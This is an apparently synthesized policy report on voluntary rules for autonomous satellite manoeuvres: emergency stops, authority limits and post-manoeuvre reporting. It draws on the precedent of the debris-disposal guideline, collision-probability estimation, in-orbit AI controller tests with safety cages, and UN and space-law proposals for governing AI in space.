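# Voluntary rules for autonomous satellites: emergency stops, limits on authority and reports after manoeuvres

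## Autonomous manoeuvres in orbit and the law that applies to them

An autonomous manoeuvre is a change of a satellite's orbit that software decides on and carries out without a person confirming it. Operators automate manoeuvres mainly to avoid collisions. In low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, objects travel at 7 to 8 kilometres a second, so even a fragment smaller than a centimetre can puncture a spacecraft's shielding. Satellites therefore change orbit when something is due to pass too close, and they have to do so more often as the number of satellites grows. No treaty prescribes how the software must behave. Voluntary guidelines, industry codes and agreements between operators cover part of this, and a state can make any of them enforceable by writing it into a licence.

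### From radar track to new orbit

Collision avoidance starts with tracking from the ground, and the US Space Surveillance Network is the main source of data. Radars and telescopes track objects down to about 10 centimetres across and estimate each one's path, with a margin of error. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) cites a European Space Agency count of more than 40,500 tracked objects of that size. The same count puts the number of untracked objects between 1 and 10 centimetres at 1.1 million, and no avoidance system, human or automatic, can steer a satellite around those.

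The next step is screening, which means checking a satellite's predicted path, including planned manoeuvres, against the paths of other objects. The US Space Force screens its whole catalogue every 24 hours, according to *CAMmary* (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for designing avoidance manoeuvres. When screening finds a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects, the operators concerned receive a standard file called a Conjunction Data Message. The message warns of the approach, but the operator still has to work out how dangerous it is. An operator may receive hundreds of these messages a week for a single satellite in low orbit. Automatic filters discard most of them, and Luna and colleagues estimate that a person must assess about two of the rest per satellite per week.

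The operator then estimates the probability of collision, usually written Pc: the chance that this particular conjunction ends in a collision. Nobody knows either object's position exactly, so the calculation treats the error in their relative position as a bell curve. For two objects that cross at high speed, the problem shrinks to a flat plane at right angles to their relative velocity. Draw a disc in that plane around one object, with a radius R equal to the two objects' radii added together, and centre the bell curve on the predicted position of the other. Pc is the share of the curve that falls inside the disc. If the position error σ is the same in every direction and at least ten times R, a short formula comes close, with d as the predicted miss distance:

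Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

For two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 300 metres, Pc is about 1 in 2,500 if the error is 200 metres. If new tracking halves the error and the predicted miss stays the same, Pc drops to about 1 in 18,000, although the satellites' paths have not changed. Very poor tracking also gives a low Pc: with an error of 2 kilometres it is about 1 in 80,000, because the curve is so wide that hardly any of it lies in the disc. Software that acted on Pc alone would therefore not move the satellite when the data were worst.

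The usual threshold for a manoeuvre is a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a recommended practice with no legal force. Operators of crewed spacecraft use 1 in 100,000. Because new tracking data often change the estimate, operators delay the decision as long as they can. Luna and colleagues say this may leave only a few hours to finish the analysis, approve a manoeuvre and send the command.

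If the decision is to move, flight-dynamics software calculates a small burn, the operator uploads it while the satellite passes over a ground station, and the thrusters fire hours or days before the encounter. The operator then issues a new ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions and velocities, so that others can screen against the new path. Otherwise they would plan around an orbit the satellite has left. Luna and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which two automatic systems each react without information about the other and set off a round of counter-manoeuvres.

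Computers already do the screening and the first filtering, but people still handle the steps between the warning message and the burn. Pavanello and colleagues describe this as manual work, with specialists on call day and night, while Luna and colleagues name Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, as the notable exception. To automate these steps, a computer on the ground can read the message, assess the risk, design the burn and upload it. Alternatively, the operator can send up only the message and leave the rest to the satellite's own computer, which allows a late correction if something unforeseen happens. Pavanello and colleagues favour the ground because the warning comes from there anyway and the computers are far more powerful. The only task they would realistically give the satellite is designing the burn, not deciding whether to make it. An operator can also halt a ground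 system by sending no more commands, but a satellite that decides for itself can receive an order to stop only when it has a radio link.

If a computer proposes a burn and an engineer approves it, the manoeuvre is not autonomous, no matter how much of the calculation the computer did.

### Fixed rules and learned controllers

Most satellites that avoid collisions automatically follow rules that engineers write in advance. When the probability of collision (Pc) passes a set value, the software calculates a burn by a known method and carries it out. The same software produces the same burn from the same conjunction message, and its owner can test it case by case. Outsiders find it harder to test because many operators treat their manoeuvre data as proprietary.

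A learned controller is a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. Nobody writes down the rule it follows, and engineers cannot yet check its correctness mathematically to the same standard as a classical controller's. Networks also tend to perform well in conditions like those of their training and badly outside them. Space agencies and laboratories have only begun to try learned controllers in orbit, and have given them narrow authority.

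*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a German experiment that it presents as the first successful in-orbit test of an AI attitude controller, which controls the direction a satellite points. On 30 October 2025 the controller turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds. It could command only the reaction wheels, spinning discs that rotate a satellite as they speed up or slow down but cannot change its orbit. Other software capped the wheels at 1,000 revolutions a minute on two axes and 500 on the third, against a physical maximum of about 16,400. The operators later raised the caps to 1,500 and 700. Experiments could last 15 minutes at most. A separate monitor, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's readings with preset limits. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second, the cage would shut the controller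 off and leave the satellite idle until an operator reset it.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory gave its network more freedom. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the network pointed a military satellite at its target within a single orbit. The laboratory had a watchdog program to hand control to a backup when the network met unfamiliar conditions, and a set of barriers to override the network at preset limits. Both ran in shadow mode during the flight, recording what they would have done without intervening. The test therefore gave evidence of when the safeguards would have intervened, but not of whether they could have taken over in time. Infobae calls the flight the first in which an AI system directly controlled an essential spacecraft function, though Djebko and colleagues had published their result eight months earlier.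 According to Mediasat's *Военные США передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту* (2026), on the same flight, there will probably be many more tests before military units use such control routinely. Later that month, Shield AI and Sedaro validated an "AI pilot" aboard another satellite in low orbit, according to SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026).

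A learned controller has also moved a robot from place to place inside the International Space Station. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to fly Astrobee, a fan-driven cube about 30 centimetres wide. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The first attempt to dock failed. The robot's position error passed a preset threshold, and the onboard software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the signal dropped out.

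Luna and colleagues' learned controller for collision avoidance has been tested only in simulation. In 1,000 episodes in the high orbit used by many communications satellites, it avoided collision 97.5 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for a rule-based controller and 27.5 per cent for a simple burn planner. Both baselines failed in more than 70 per cent of episodes, so they are poor stand-ins for the systems operators use. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether a learned controller would outperform those systems.

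### Halting, limiting and reporting

The experiments contain small-scale versions of the measures that a guideline for autonomous manoeuvres could require. In an emergency stop mode, the software stops manoeuvring on its own and the satellite keeps to a path that others can predict. InnoCube's idle state comes close, but InnoCube could idle because it has solar panels on every long side, so it charges even while tumbling, and it was not trying to avoid anything. A constellation satellite that stops manoeuvring still has upcoming conjunctions, and somebody has to take over handling them. An emergency stop also differs from safe mode, the reduced state a spacecraft enters after a fault to preserve power and communications.

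An authority limit restricts what the software may do without human approval. It can cap the size of a burn, for example, or keep the satellite out of a zone. The cap on InnoCube's wheels is one such limit. Limits are difficult to set because a very tight one would stop the software from avoiding a conjunction that tracking revealed late. A useful limit therefore also needs a rule for what happens when the software reaches it.

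A post-manoeuvre report is a notice to other operators or to a regulator that explains what an autonomous manoeuvre did and why. The new ephemeris covers only where the satellite is going. The reasons for a manoeuvre are harder to recover afterwards. After the Astrobee test, Chapin and colleagues suspected that the robot had misjudged its position because the station was moving, but they could not establish from their data why the docking failed. A duty to report is of little use if the operator has not recorded the software's inputs.

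Djebko and colleagues took the design of their Safety Cage from a machine-learning handbook of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common technical standards for European space projects. The stop and the limits on InnoCube therefore come from published guidance, and treaty law contains nothing comparable.

### Who answers for a satellite

The basic legal text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and supervise what its companies do there. This is why satellite operators need licences. The article does not distinguish between a person and a program giving the command to fire a thruster, so a state is as responsible for a company's autonomous satellites as for its other satellites.

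The Liability Convention of 1972 governs compensation for damage caused by space objects. A state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is a launching state and can be liable for the damage the object causes. Liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not prove fault. For damage in orbit, a launching state is liable only if there was fault. *The Cologne Manual on Space Traffic Management* (University of Cologne, 2025) explains that fault is required there because those who operate in space willingly expose themselves to the risk.

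The convention does not define fault, which is a problem when satellites act autonomously. *Legal aspects of Active Debris Removal (ADR)* (Tian, 2024), a doctoral thesis, draws on comparative work that treats fault as a failure to behave as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. A tribunal can examine what an engineer knew when ignoring a warning, but if software makes the choice, it would mostly have to judge earlier conduct, including how the operator tested the system, what limits it set and whether anyone could have stopped the software. No treaty specifies what a reasonable operator does on those points.

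Binding rules on autonomous manoeuvres are unlikely soon. The United Nations has produced no space treaties since the five it produced in the 1960s and 1970s, and Tian considers a new one infeasible in the near future. The Cologne Manual, the work of more than 40 experts, describes the current management of space traffic as ad hoc and offers eleven voluntary guidelines. Under these, operators should give notice before every manoeuvre and name a contact who can take responsibility for decisions about the satellite, but none of the guidelines covers software that makes those decisions. The legal study of AI in space is also young. A working group of the International Institute of Space Law discussed Article VI and the Liability Convention in *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024). The Institute's president presented the result as a contribution to a "nascent international discussion"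 and expressly not as the Institute's formal position.

### Soft law and the reasons to follow it

Lawyers call voluntary rules of this kind soft law, meaning written rules that states or companies agree to follow but that are not legally binding. The term covers UN General Assembly resolutions, technical guidelines and industry codes. Soft law can later become binding. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of nine principles for space, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty included those principles with little change.

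Companies have several commercial motives for compliance, which are plausible but less well documented than the legal motive. An insurer can ask how an operator handles conjunctions before it sets a premium, and a customer can write an industry standard into a contract. This gives them no influence over operators without insurance or outside customers, respectively. Reciprocity also encourages compliance, because an operator that shares accurate ephemerides gains most if its neighbours do the same, and it can hardly complain that they share nothing if it shares nothing itself. Fear of regulation has a similar effect, since a code that companies already follow gives a government less reason to impose a stricter one. If rules do come, the regulator may start from that code. Tian cites the industry guidelines on satellite servicing, which informed an international standard in 2022. She adds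 that states sometimes comply because they come to regard the behaviour as proper, rather than because they have weighed the consequences.

The legal motive for following a guideline is its value as evidence. If fault means falling short of reasonable conduct, a widely accepted guideline can show what conduct is reasonable. On this view, an operator's compliance would help its state argue that there was no fault, and disregard of the guideline would count against it. The Cologne Manual similarly treats departure from the due care expected in space traffic as possible fault. Tian also cites the law of the sea. In 2011 an international tribunal's seabed chamber observed that "best environmental practices" may have become part of states' duty of due diligence, and Tian argues that the same reasoning applies to space.

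Tian concedes that it is unclear how much weight a tribunal would give a voluntary text. That uncertainty helps states reach agreement, because they agree to such guidelines only if they are not binding, and many would hesitate if the link to liability were plain from the start. However, a guideline can serve as evidence of due care only on the points it covers. If it does not cover emergency stops, limits on authority and reports after manoeuvres, it gives a tribunal no standard for judging the software that controls autonomous manoeuvres.

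## How a voluntary disposal guideline became a licence condition

Of the voluntary rules for space, the one on dead satellites has gone furthest towards becoming enforceable. A satellite that has failed or run out of fuel stays in orbit and cannot move out of the way of others. In low orbits the thin upper air slows it until it falls and mostly burns up, but higher up this can take centuries. Under the voluntary rule, operators should ensure that a satellite leaves low Earth orbit within 25 years of the end of its mission. In the United States this became a five-year limit that licence holders must meet.

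### From a NASA figure to an engineering standard

NASA proposed the 25-year figure in the 1990s, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recounted in *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022). It was a compromise, because a shorter period would clear dead satellites sooner but require operators to lower them further first, which uses more propellant and complicates the mission.

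Other countries took up the figure through the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which NASA and the European, Russian and Japanese agencies founded in 1993 and which now has 13 member agencies. According to Tian, the members decided in 1999 to write common guidelines. The working group on debris mitigation and the steering group drafted them, and the agencies adopted them by consensus in 2002. The guidelines described practices the agencies had already identified and evaluated. For low orbits, they recommended bringing a satellite straight down or, where appropriate, leaving it in an orbit from which it would fall within 25 years. The 2021 version also recommends that disposal succeed at least 90 per cent of the time.

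The IADC presented its guidelines to the United Nations space committee, COPUOS, in 2003. A COPUOS subcommittee adopted its own seven guidelines in 2007, the full committee endorsed them, and the General Assembly did the same that December in resolution 62/217. This gave the rule the backing of states rather than agencies, but Guideline 6 gives no time limit. It recommends only that operators remove satellites from low orbit or leave them where they will not stay for long. The text refers readers to the latest IADC version for detail, so the agencies could revise their time limit without reopening the UN text.

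Neither document was easy to apply in a factory or a contract. Tian cites engineers who found that the wording of such guidelines left room for different interpretations. The International Organization for Standardization addressed this with ISO 24113, a voluntary standard that turns the recommendations into requirements an engineer can verify. It first published the standard in 2010 and has revised it three times, most recently in 2023. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization adopted the 2011 edition as its own standard in 2012.

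### The United States: from disclosure to a deadline

The FCC became involved because it licenses the radio transmissions that commercial satellites depend on. The rules that the FCC (2004) adopted required applicants to submit a debris mitigation plan. Most of the requirements concerned disclosure. Applicants had to state that they had assessed and limited the risk of explosions and collisions, and they had to describe their disposal plans, including any fuel they would set aside for disposal. The rules did not mention the 25-year limit, but the FCC consistently applied it when deciding on licences for satellites outside geostationary orbit. The guideline therefore affected licences long before it appeared in a regulation.

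In November 2018 the Commission proposed to revise the rules. The updated rules, in the FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020), required applicants who planned to let a satellite re-enter to state how long re-entry would take. The Commission also asked whether 25 years was still appropriate. One option was a "safe harbour", under which five years would be accepted without further argument and applicants could try to justify a longer period.

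On 29 September 2022 the FCC chose a firm limit instead. A satellite that ends its mission in or passing through the region below 2,000 kilometres, and whose operator relies on uncontrolled re-entry, must come down as soon as practicable and within five years. The five years run from when the satellite can no longer carry out avoidance manoeuvres or, if it never could, from when it completes its main task. The limit also covers foreign operators who want to serve the US market. The Commission exempted satellites already in orbit and gave operators with existing authorisations two years to adapt, so the limit applied only to their launches after 29 September 2024. The FCC's *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024) announced approval of the accompanying paperwork requirements that August.

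The main reason for the change was that NASA had chosen the 25-year limit before anyone proposed constellations of thousands of satellites. One commenter calculated that a typical satellite left in orbit for 25 years makes 135,000 uncontrolled circuits and passes 800 working spacecraft. The old limit also gave operators a reason to stay just below 650 kilometres, where drag alone would bring a satellite down within 25 years. Astroscale, a debris-removal company, argued that this had crowded the altitudes around and below 600 to 650 kilometres.

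The opposing evidence came from NASA's debris office, which had simulated 200 years of traffic and found that a five-year limit would reduce debris by 10 per cent. The office did not consider this benefit statistically significant. Several companies and a small-satellite association cited the study to argue for keeping the 25-year limit. Critics replied that debris below about 800 kilometres falls out of orbit within decades, so a count after two centuries leaves most of it out, even though operators at those heights have to avoid it in the meantime. NASA's study was about whether debris accumulates over centuries, while the Commission was also concerned with how often satellites would have to avoid each other in the next few decades. The Commission admitted that it could not easily put a value on the benefits, so it relied on judgement in concluding that they exceed the costs.

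NASA also warned that a shorter limit would restrict launches of its small research satellites, which only atmospheric drag can bring down. The Commission refused a blanket exemption but agreed to consider waivers for research missions. It also refused a general exception for satellites that fail, and said it would not grant waivers liberally.

By the time of the vote, the argument had shifted to who should make the rule. The Space Review reported that no company opposed the final proposal, but two days before the vote, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee asked for a delay. They did not object to the five-year limit. In *Science Committee Leaders Send Letter to FCC on Orbital Debris Mitigation Standards*, they warned of uncertainty and conflicting guidance, since NASA had led international work on the subject for decades. SpaceNews quoted their complaint that the FCC was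 acting "without clear authority from Congress". In 2026 the committee repeated the objection against a broader FCC licensing proposal. The dispute matters for any guideline imposed through a licence, because the condition depends on the regulator's power to impose it.

France used its 2008 space operations law instead of radio licences. The law requires operators to obtain government authorisation. A 2011 technical regulation called for controlled re-entry from low orbit or, where an operator could show that this was impossible, departure within 25 years. Both texts appear in *Guidelines, Codes of Conduct and Best Practices*, a list kept by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

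### Whether operators acted before they had to

The European Space Agency (ESA) publishes compliance figures every year. The latest edition (ESA 2026) uses tracking data because ESA cannot always identify a satellite's owner, and owners might not answer questions. ESA treats a satellite with propulsion as finished after a full calendar year without any sign of orbit control, unless the satellite makes a controlled re-entry. It then estimates how strongly the air slows the satellite and projects the orbit forward to re-entry. The result depends on solar activity, which changes the density of the upper atmosphere over an 11-year cycle. For satellites with an estimated 5 to 50 years left in orbit, ESA therefore repeats the projection from different years of the cycle and, for near-circular orbits, takes the median.

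ESA also records whether the operator tried to dispose of the satellite. The table gives percentages for satellites whose missions ended from 2020 to 2024, measured against the 25-year limit.

| Mass | Low enough already, no action | Low enough already, disposal action anyway | Too high, then lowered enough | Controlled re-entry | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
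| 10 to 100 kg | 86.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 40.0 | 51.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 43 |

When satellites under 100 kilograms comply, it is almost entirely because they fly low, so their compliance is little evidence that their operators would use fuel to obey a guideline. Among satellites over a tonne, whose mission orbits are more often too high, 43 per cent miss the limit. That share has hardly changed since 2000, although the guideline has existed for more than two decades.

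The middle group, made up mostly of satellites from large constellations, gives the best evidence of voluntary action. In about half of these cases the operator took disposal action although the orbit already met the 25-year limit. The FCC's five-year rule cannot have required this, because it exempted satellites already in orbit and gave authorised systems until September 2024. Individual licences may have required it in some cases, since the Commission sets conditions case by case. Constellation operators also benefit from disposal themselves, because a dead satellite left at its working altitude endangers their other satellites.

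Compliance is lower if we leave out the satellites that needed no action. Among those that started too high, the share that came down far enough to meet the 25-year limit ranged from 5 to 85 per cent over the last decade, depending on the year, with a rising trend. For a five-year limit, the range was 5 to 65 per cent. Constellations behave very differently from other satellites, so each year's average depends heavily on how many constellation satellites retire that year. When ESA forecasts future debris, it assumes that disposal succeeds for 15 per cent of satellites outside constellations, compared with the IADC's target of 90 per cent. ESA derives its figure from missions that ended in 2017 or later.

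The change is clearer for rocket stages. The share that made a controlled re-entry after launch rose from 10 per cent to more than 65 per cent over the last decade. According to ESA (2025), 2024 was the first year in which controlled re-entries of rocket stages outnumbered uncontrolled ones. A controlled re-entry is always deliberate, and the FCC's rule covers satellites, not rocket stages. Disposal is also always deliberate in geostationary orbit, where there is no air to bring anything down. The guidelines ask operators to move old satellites from that orbit to a higher one, and in recent years 70 to 90 per cent of satellites have met the criteria.

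The guideline may also be part of the reason some satellites comply "naturally". In their slides for an ESA conference, Josses and Sanchez Ortiz (2026) observed that the most popular orbits now meet the 25-year limit "by selection". Astroscale, in its complaint about crowding, assumes that the limit influenced the choice of these orbits. Low orbits have other attractions, though, such as a shorter delay for internet traffic. ESA's data record where satellites went but not why, so they don't show how much of this compliance is due to the guideline.

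On this evidence, disposal practice changed before the five-year rule took effect, but mainly for rocket stages and large constellations. Operators of heavy satellites in higher orbits, who would have had to give up fuel, changed much less. The American case is also not a clean test of voluntary rules, because the FCC had been applying the 25-year limit through its licences since 2004.

### What the rule had in its favour

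Because the disposal rule has only one number in it, the FCC could shorten the limit from 25 years to five without changing the idea of the rule. ESA made the same change for its own projects in 2023, and added a cap of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a dead satellite collides with anything larger than a centimetre before it re-enters. The drawback of a single limit is that operators tend to treat it as a target. US government guidance asks for disposal time to be "as short as practicable" and no more than 25 years, and the FCC worried that copying only the figure would give operators no reason to do better. In a statement accompanying the 2022 order, an FCC commissioner argued that few operators would aim for 25 years if they had to pay for the risk they impose on others.

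Outsiders can also check whether a satellite has come down in time, so the FCC could leave the method to the operator. *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* praised this kind of rule as "tough, sensible, and performance-based". Compliance is harder to check for another recommendation in the same IADC guidelines, that operators drain the tanks and batteries of old satellites, which could otherwise explode. ESA publishes no compliance figure for this because, from the ground, venting fuel can look like an ordinary orbit correction.

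Finally, engineers at the agencies that flew the satellites wrote the guideline. They wrote down what they already knew how to do, and the technical arguments were largely over by the time diplomats at COPUOS received the text.

These advantages apply unequally to emergency stops, authority limits and post-manoeuvre reports. Authority limits are the easiest to express as numbers but harder to check. Tracking can reveal a large burn but may miss a small one, and it cannot show whether a person approved a burn above the limit, so a regulator would need the operator's records.

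A rule on emergency stops could also set a number, such as the longest permitted time between the order to stop and the last automatic burn. Outsiders can see that a satellite has stopped manoeuvring, but not whether it was ordered to stop or had no reason to move. They also cannot tell whether the stop would work until somebody uses it. The FCC handles a similar problem with disposal, which happens years after it grants the licence, by requiring applicants to show in advance that their chosen method has at least a 90 per cent chance of success. A regulator could ask for comparable evidence from tests of a stop function.

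The duty to report is most like the disposal rule, because it can have a deadline in hours and the recipient knows whether a report has arrived. Missing reports are harder to detect because, as ESA notes, an avoidance manoeuvre can look like routine orbit control. Tracking data would show that a satellite moved, but not whether software made the decision, and the recipient would still have to trust the operator's account of the reasons.

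No group like the IADC has written the rules on emergency stops, limits on authority or reports after manoeuvres. When the IADC issued its disposal guideline in 2002, the space agencies could describe their own practice. Companies now have much of the experience with autonomous manoeuvres, so agency engineers would need their help to write a comparable text.

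## United Nations guidelines and the proposals for AI in space

COPUOS, the United Nations committee that endorsed the debris guidelines in 2007, adopted a much broader set in 2019. These 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities cover national regulation, safe operations, international cooperation and research. They apply to all satellites, including those steered by software, but do not mention the software. Legal scholars and UN researchers have since proposed texts specifically on AI in space. COPUOS has set up an expert group on a related subject, tracking objects in orbit and sharing data about them.

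### The sustainability guidelines

COPUOS works by consensus, so it can adopt a text only if no member state objects. Its working group on sustainability began in 2010, agreed on 12 guidelines in 2016 and had 21 by 2018. COPUOS's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (2018), a paper by the group's chair, contains only the guidelines on which members had reached consensus. The full committee adopted them in June 2019. Because any member could block the text, much of its wording is cautious. States "should" do things "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable", and the preamble rules out any new legal obligation.

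Four of the guidelines are directly relevant to autonomous manoeuvres. Guideline A.3 concerns supervision, which Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already requires. Under it, states should encourage each operator to write its own safety requirements and procedures for every phase of a mission, to assess the risks its activities create and to reduce them as far as feasible. They should also ensure that the operator's management names a contact point who can pass information to the authorities quickly and help coordinate urgent measures.

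Under Guideline B.1, states should exchange up-to-date contact details for the bodies they authorise to handle information about conjunctions and other events in orbit, directly or through the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. At a minimum, each state should provide a national focal point, which need not be a contact at the satellite company. An operator worried about a foreign satellite might therefore reach a ministry that then has to find the right engineer. States should also share information about situations that may affect safety, but only "on a voluntary basis and as mutually agreed".

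Guideline B.2 recommends more accurate measurement of orbital data and common standards for sharing them. It sets no deadline for issuing a new ephemeris after a manoeuvre.

Guideline B.4 is the most specific. Operators should assess conjunctions throughout controlled flight for every spacecraft that can change its path, checking both current and planned paths. Operators that cannot do this themselves should seek help from an organisation that works around the clock. The guideline sets no probability of collision at which a satellite should move, no deadline for the operator's decision, and no rule for which of two satellites should give way. It recommends that states consult each other to develop consistent criteria for calculating that probability and deciding on manoeuvres.

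Some writers treat these guidelines as already covering AI. In *New Challenges for International Space Law*, a paper for the SpaceOps conference, Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023) say that the guidelines encourage the use of technical standards in regulation, "including for space AI systems". The guidelines recommend that states consider standards from the International Organization for Standardization and other bodies. However, they do not mention AI, autonomy or automation, so the extension to AI is the paper's inference.

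The inference is reasonable up to a point. The preamble makes the guidelines relevant to all space activities and all phases of a mission, and Guideline B.4 applies to a burn whether a person or software ordered it. If software commands a burn without screening the new path, the operator has fallen short of the guideline. But an operator could comply fully with B.4 while using software that nobody can stop.

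The guidelines contain no recommendation on halting automatic manoeuvres. The term "safe mode" appears once, in a guideline on space weather, as an example of how a satellite might recover from a damaging solar storm. The guidelines also do not limit what a satellite may do without human approval. The voluntary exchange of safety information under B.1 comes closest to a post-manoeuvre report, but each state decides what to share and when, and does not have to explain a particular manoeuvre.

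Compliance is hard to judge because the evidence is mostly what governments say about themselves. States can describe their experience to COPUOS, but nobody inspects them, and there is no equivalent of ESA's annual count of dead satellites. According to Graham and colleagues, Australia's government has agreed to lead the implementation of the guidelines. A South African speaker said that her country's licensing increasingly takes debris into account, and that a review of its space law may add operational safety standards. Her remarks appear in *Legal Approaches for a Safe Space Environment* (2026), a summary of talks that the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) organised beside a COPUOS meeting in April. Licences in both countries could eventually include a version of these guidelines, though neither account covers conditions for automated satellites.

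### The expert group and the question of an AI agenda item

The most relevant work now under way at COPUOS concerns space situational awareness, which means knowing what is in orbit, where it is and where it is going. COPUOS set up an expert group on the subject in 2025, chaired by the United Arab Emirates, with a mandate until 2028. In June, the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026) reported that the group had more than 120 experts from 43 countries. In November, WAM (2026) reported that 96 experts in 40 countries had contributed and 18 UN member states had given briefings.

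The group is drafting two recommendations. One would establish points of contact for satellite operators and channels for coordination at any hour. This would go further than Guideline B.1, because another operator could reach the people who fly the satellite without going through a government office. If software decides on the manoeuvres, the person who answers must be able to see what the software is about to do and halt it. WAM's description of the draft does not include that authority, but a short addition could supply it.

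The other recommendation would improve the exchange of orbital information and data on spacecraft characteristics. If those characteristics include size, the exchange would considerably affect automatic collision avoidance, because the probability of collision (Pc) grows with the square of the two objects' combined radius. In the earlier example of two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres, the Pc was about 1 in 2,500. If one operator had not disclosed a large solar panel and the true combined radius were 20 metres, the Pc would be about 1 in 600, and software using the smaller radius would underestimate the risk by a factor of four. Other operators would also benefit from knowing whether a satellite moves automatically, but WAM does not mention this among the data that the group wants states to exchange.

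It is less clear whether COPUOS has an agenda item on AI. The IISL working group recommended one in 2024, but accounts of the 2026 meetings give no sign that the committee has taken up the idea. WAM's list of subjects at the June session includes sustainability, climate action and exploration but not AI, and none of the six talks at the April symposium was about AI. This is weak evidence, since a news report and a symposium programme are not the committee's agenda. April was also a poor time to add a subject, because a UN cash shortage had forced the Legal Subcommittee to change its schedule.

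The committee's discussions of space traffic have not got as far as rules either. At the April symposium, Guoyu Wang of the Beijing Institute of Technology said that international talks were still limited to basic concepts, such as the definition of space traffic management, and basic mechanisms, such as notification and consultation.

### Three proposals for governing AI in space

The IISL working group's 2024 report contains the most detailed proposals. It recommends three non-binding routes instead of amending the Outer Space Treaty.

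One proposal would begin with an international code of conduct for space and add clauses on AI. The European Union proposed such a code after 2007, and the draft covered both civil and military operations. Talks in New York in 2015 ended without adoption, after critics had called the process opaque and exclusive. The chair concluded that negotiations under a General Assembly mandate had the most support, but the EU could not agree internally to continue. States would therefore have to revive the code before adding clauses on AI.

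One of the proposed clauses would keep AI systems under human control, either with a human in the loop, who controls the system directly, or with a human on the loop, who monitors the system as it acts by itself and can intervene. The second arrangement permits autonomous manoeuvres, but the clause does not specify how closely the person must watch. A satellite that communicates only with ground stations is out of contact for much of each orbit, so a monitor may learn of a burn only after it has happened. In its discussion of weapons, the working group acknowledges that communication delays make real-time intervention from the ground impractical.

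Under another clause, programmers should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the only explicit stopping provision in the three proposals, but it would need more work before an operator could apply it. It gives the ability to programmers, while the people on duty during a conjunction work for the operator. It covers only unintended behaviour, yet a satellite can do exactly what its designers intended and still move into a path that another operator has chosen. After an emergency stop, a satellite also needs a predictable path and somebody to handle its next conjunctions, and the clause provides for neither.

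The working group does not propose any limit on the size of a burn or any forbidden zone. Its closest recommendation, in the executive summary, is for fail-safes against unapproved actions, although the term could cover almost anything. The summary also recommends decision logs and clear chains of command. A log would preserve the information needed for a post-manoeuvre report, but the working group does not say who should receive it or when. It does propose reporting on the capabilities and limitations of AI systems, but an operator could do this once, before launch, without ever reporting a manoeuvre.

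The second route the working group suggests is a General Assembly resolution on AI in space, modelled on the Assembly's general resolution on AI of March 2024. The new resolution would encourage states to test systems before deployment, monitor risks and learn from incidents. It could give political support to later work but would contain little that engineers could use.

The third route is through COPUOS itself. States would first put AI on the Legal Subcommittee's agenda, then hold informal consultations during its sessions, and finally create a working group. The subcommittee took the same steps on space resources. The new group could take evidence from companies and academics and divide its work among subgroups, one of them on debris. The working group that wrote the report also suggests borrowing from aviation and maritime rules.

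Graham and colleagues propose a "bottom-up" process that starts outside the UN. Non-governmental bodies would write voluntary guidance, states would then enforce it through national law, and a binding international agreement would come last. The first document could be a set of "Guidelines for Automated Activities in Space" modelled on the sustainability guidelines. At the national stage, licence applicants would submit an AI impact assessment showing that their systems are safe and responsible. Regulators could also require certified models, records of how developers trained them and measures to make the models' decisions explainable. Insurers might ask for the same documents before agreeing to cover a satellite.

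The paper deals more with how rules become binding than with what they should contain. It does not propose emergency stops, limits on authority or reports after manoeuvres. A regulator could ask about all three in an impact assessment, but an assessment made before launch cannot show what the software did afterwards. The paper does discuss a registry of spacecraft that use AI, listing each model's type, purpose, maker and training data. It predicts that operators will resist disclosing this information, partly because doing so could expose them to legal claims after an accident.

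These two proposals are not independent. Anne-Sophie Martin, who co-wrote the SpaceOps paper with two others, was also a member of the IISL working group, whose clauses for the code of conduct rely on an article she wrote with Steven Freeland in 2020. The proposals' agreement on soft law is therefore weaker evidence of opinion among space lawyers than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

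*Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a study of AI and space security from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a hypothetical accident. A satellite's AI system malfunctions and miscalculates the path of some debris, and the satellite makes an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre and collides with a working satellite. The study uses the case to show how hard it would be to prove fault under the Liability Convention. If a system adapts after launch, investigators may be unable to tell whether a decision came from the original design or from something the system learned later, and they may not be able to reconstruct its reasoning at all.

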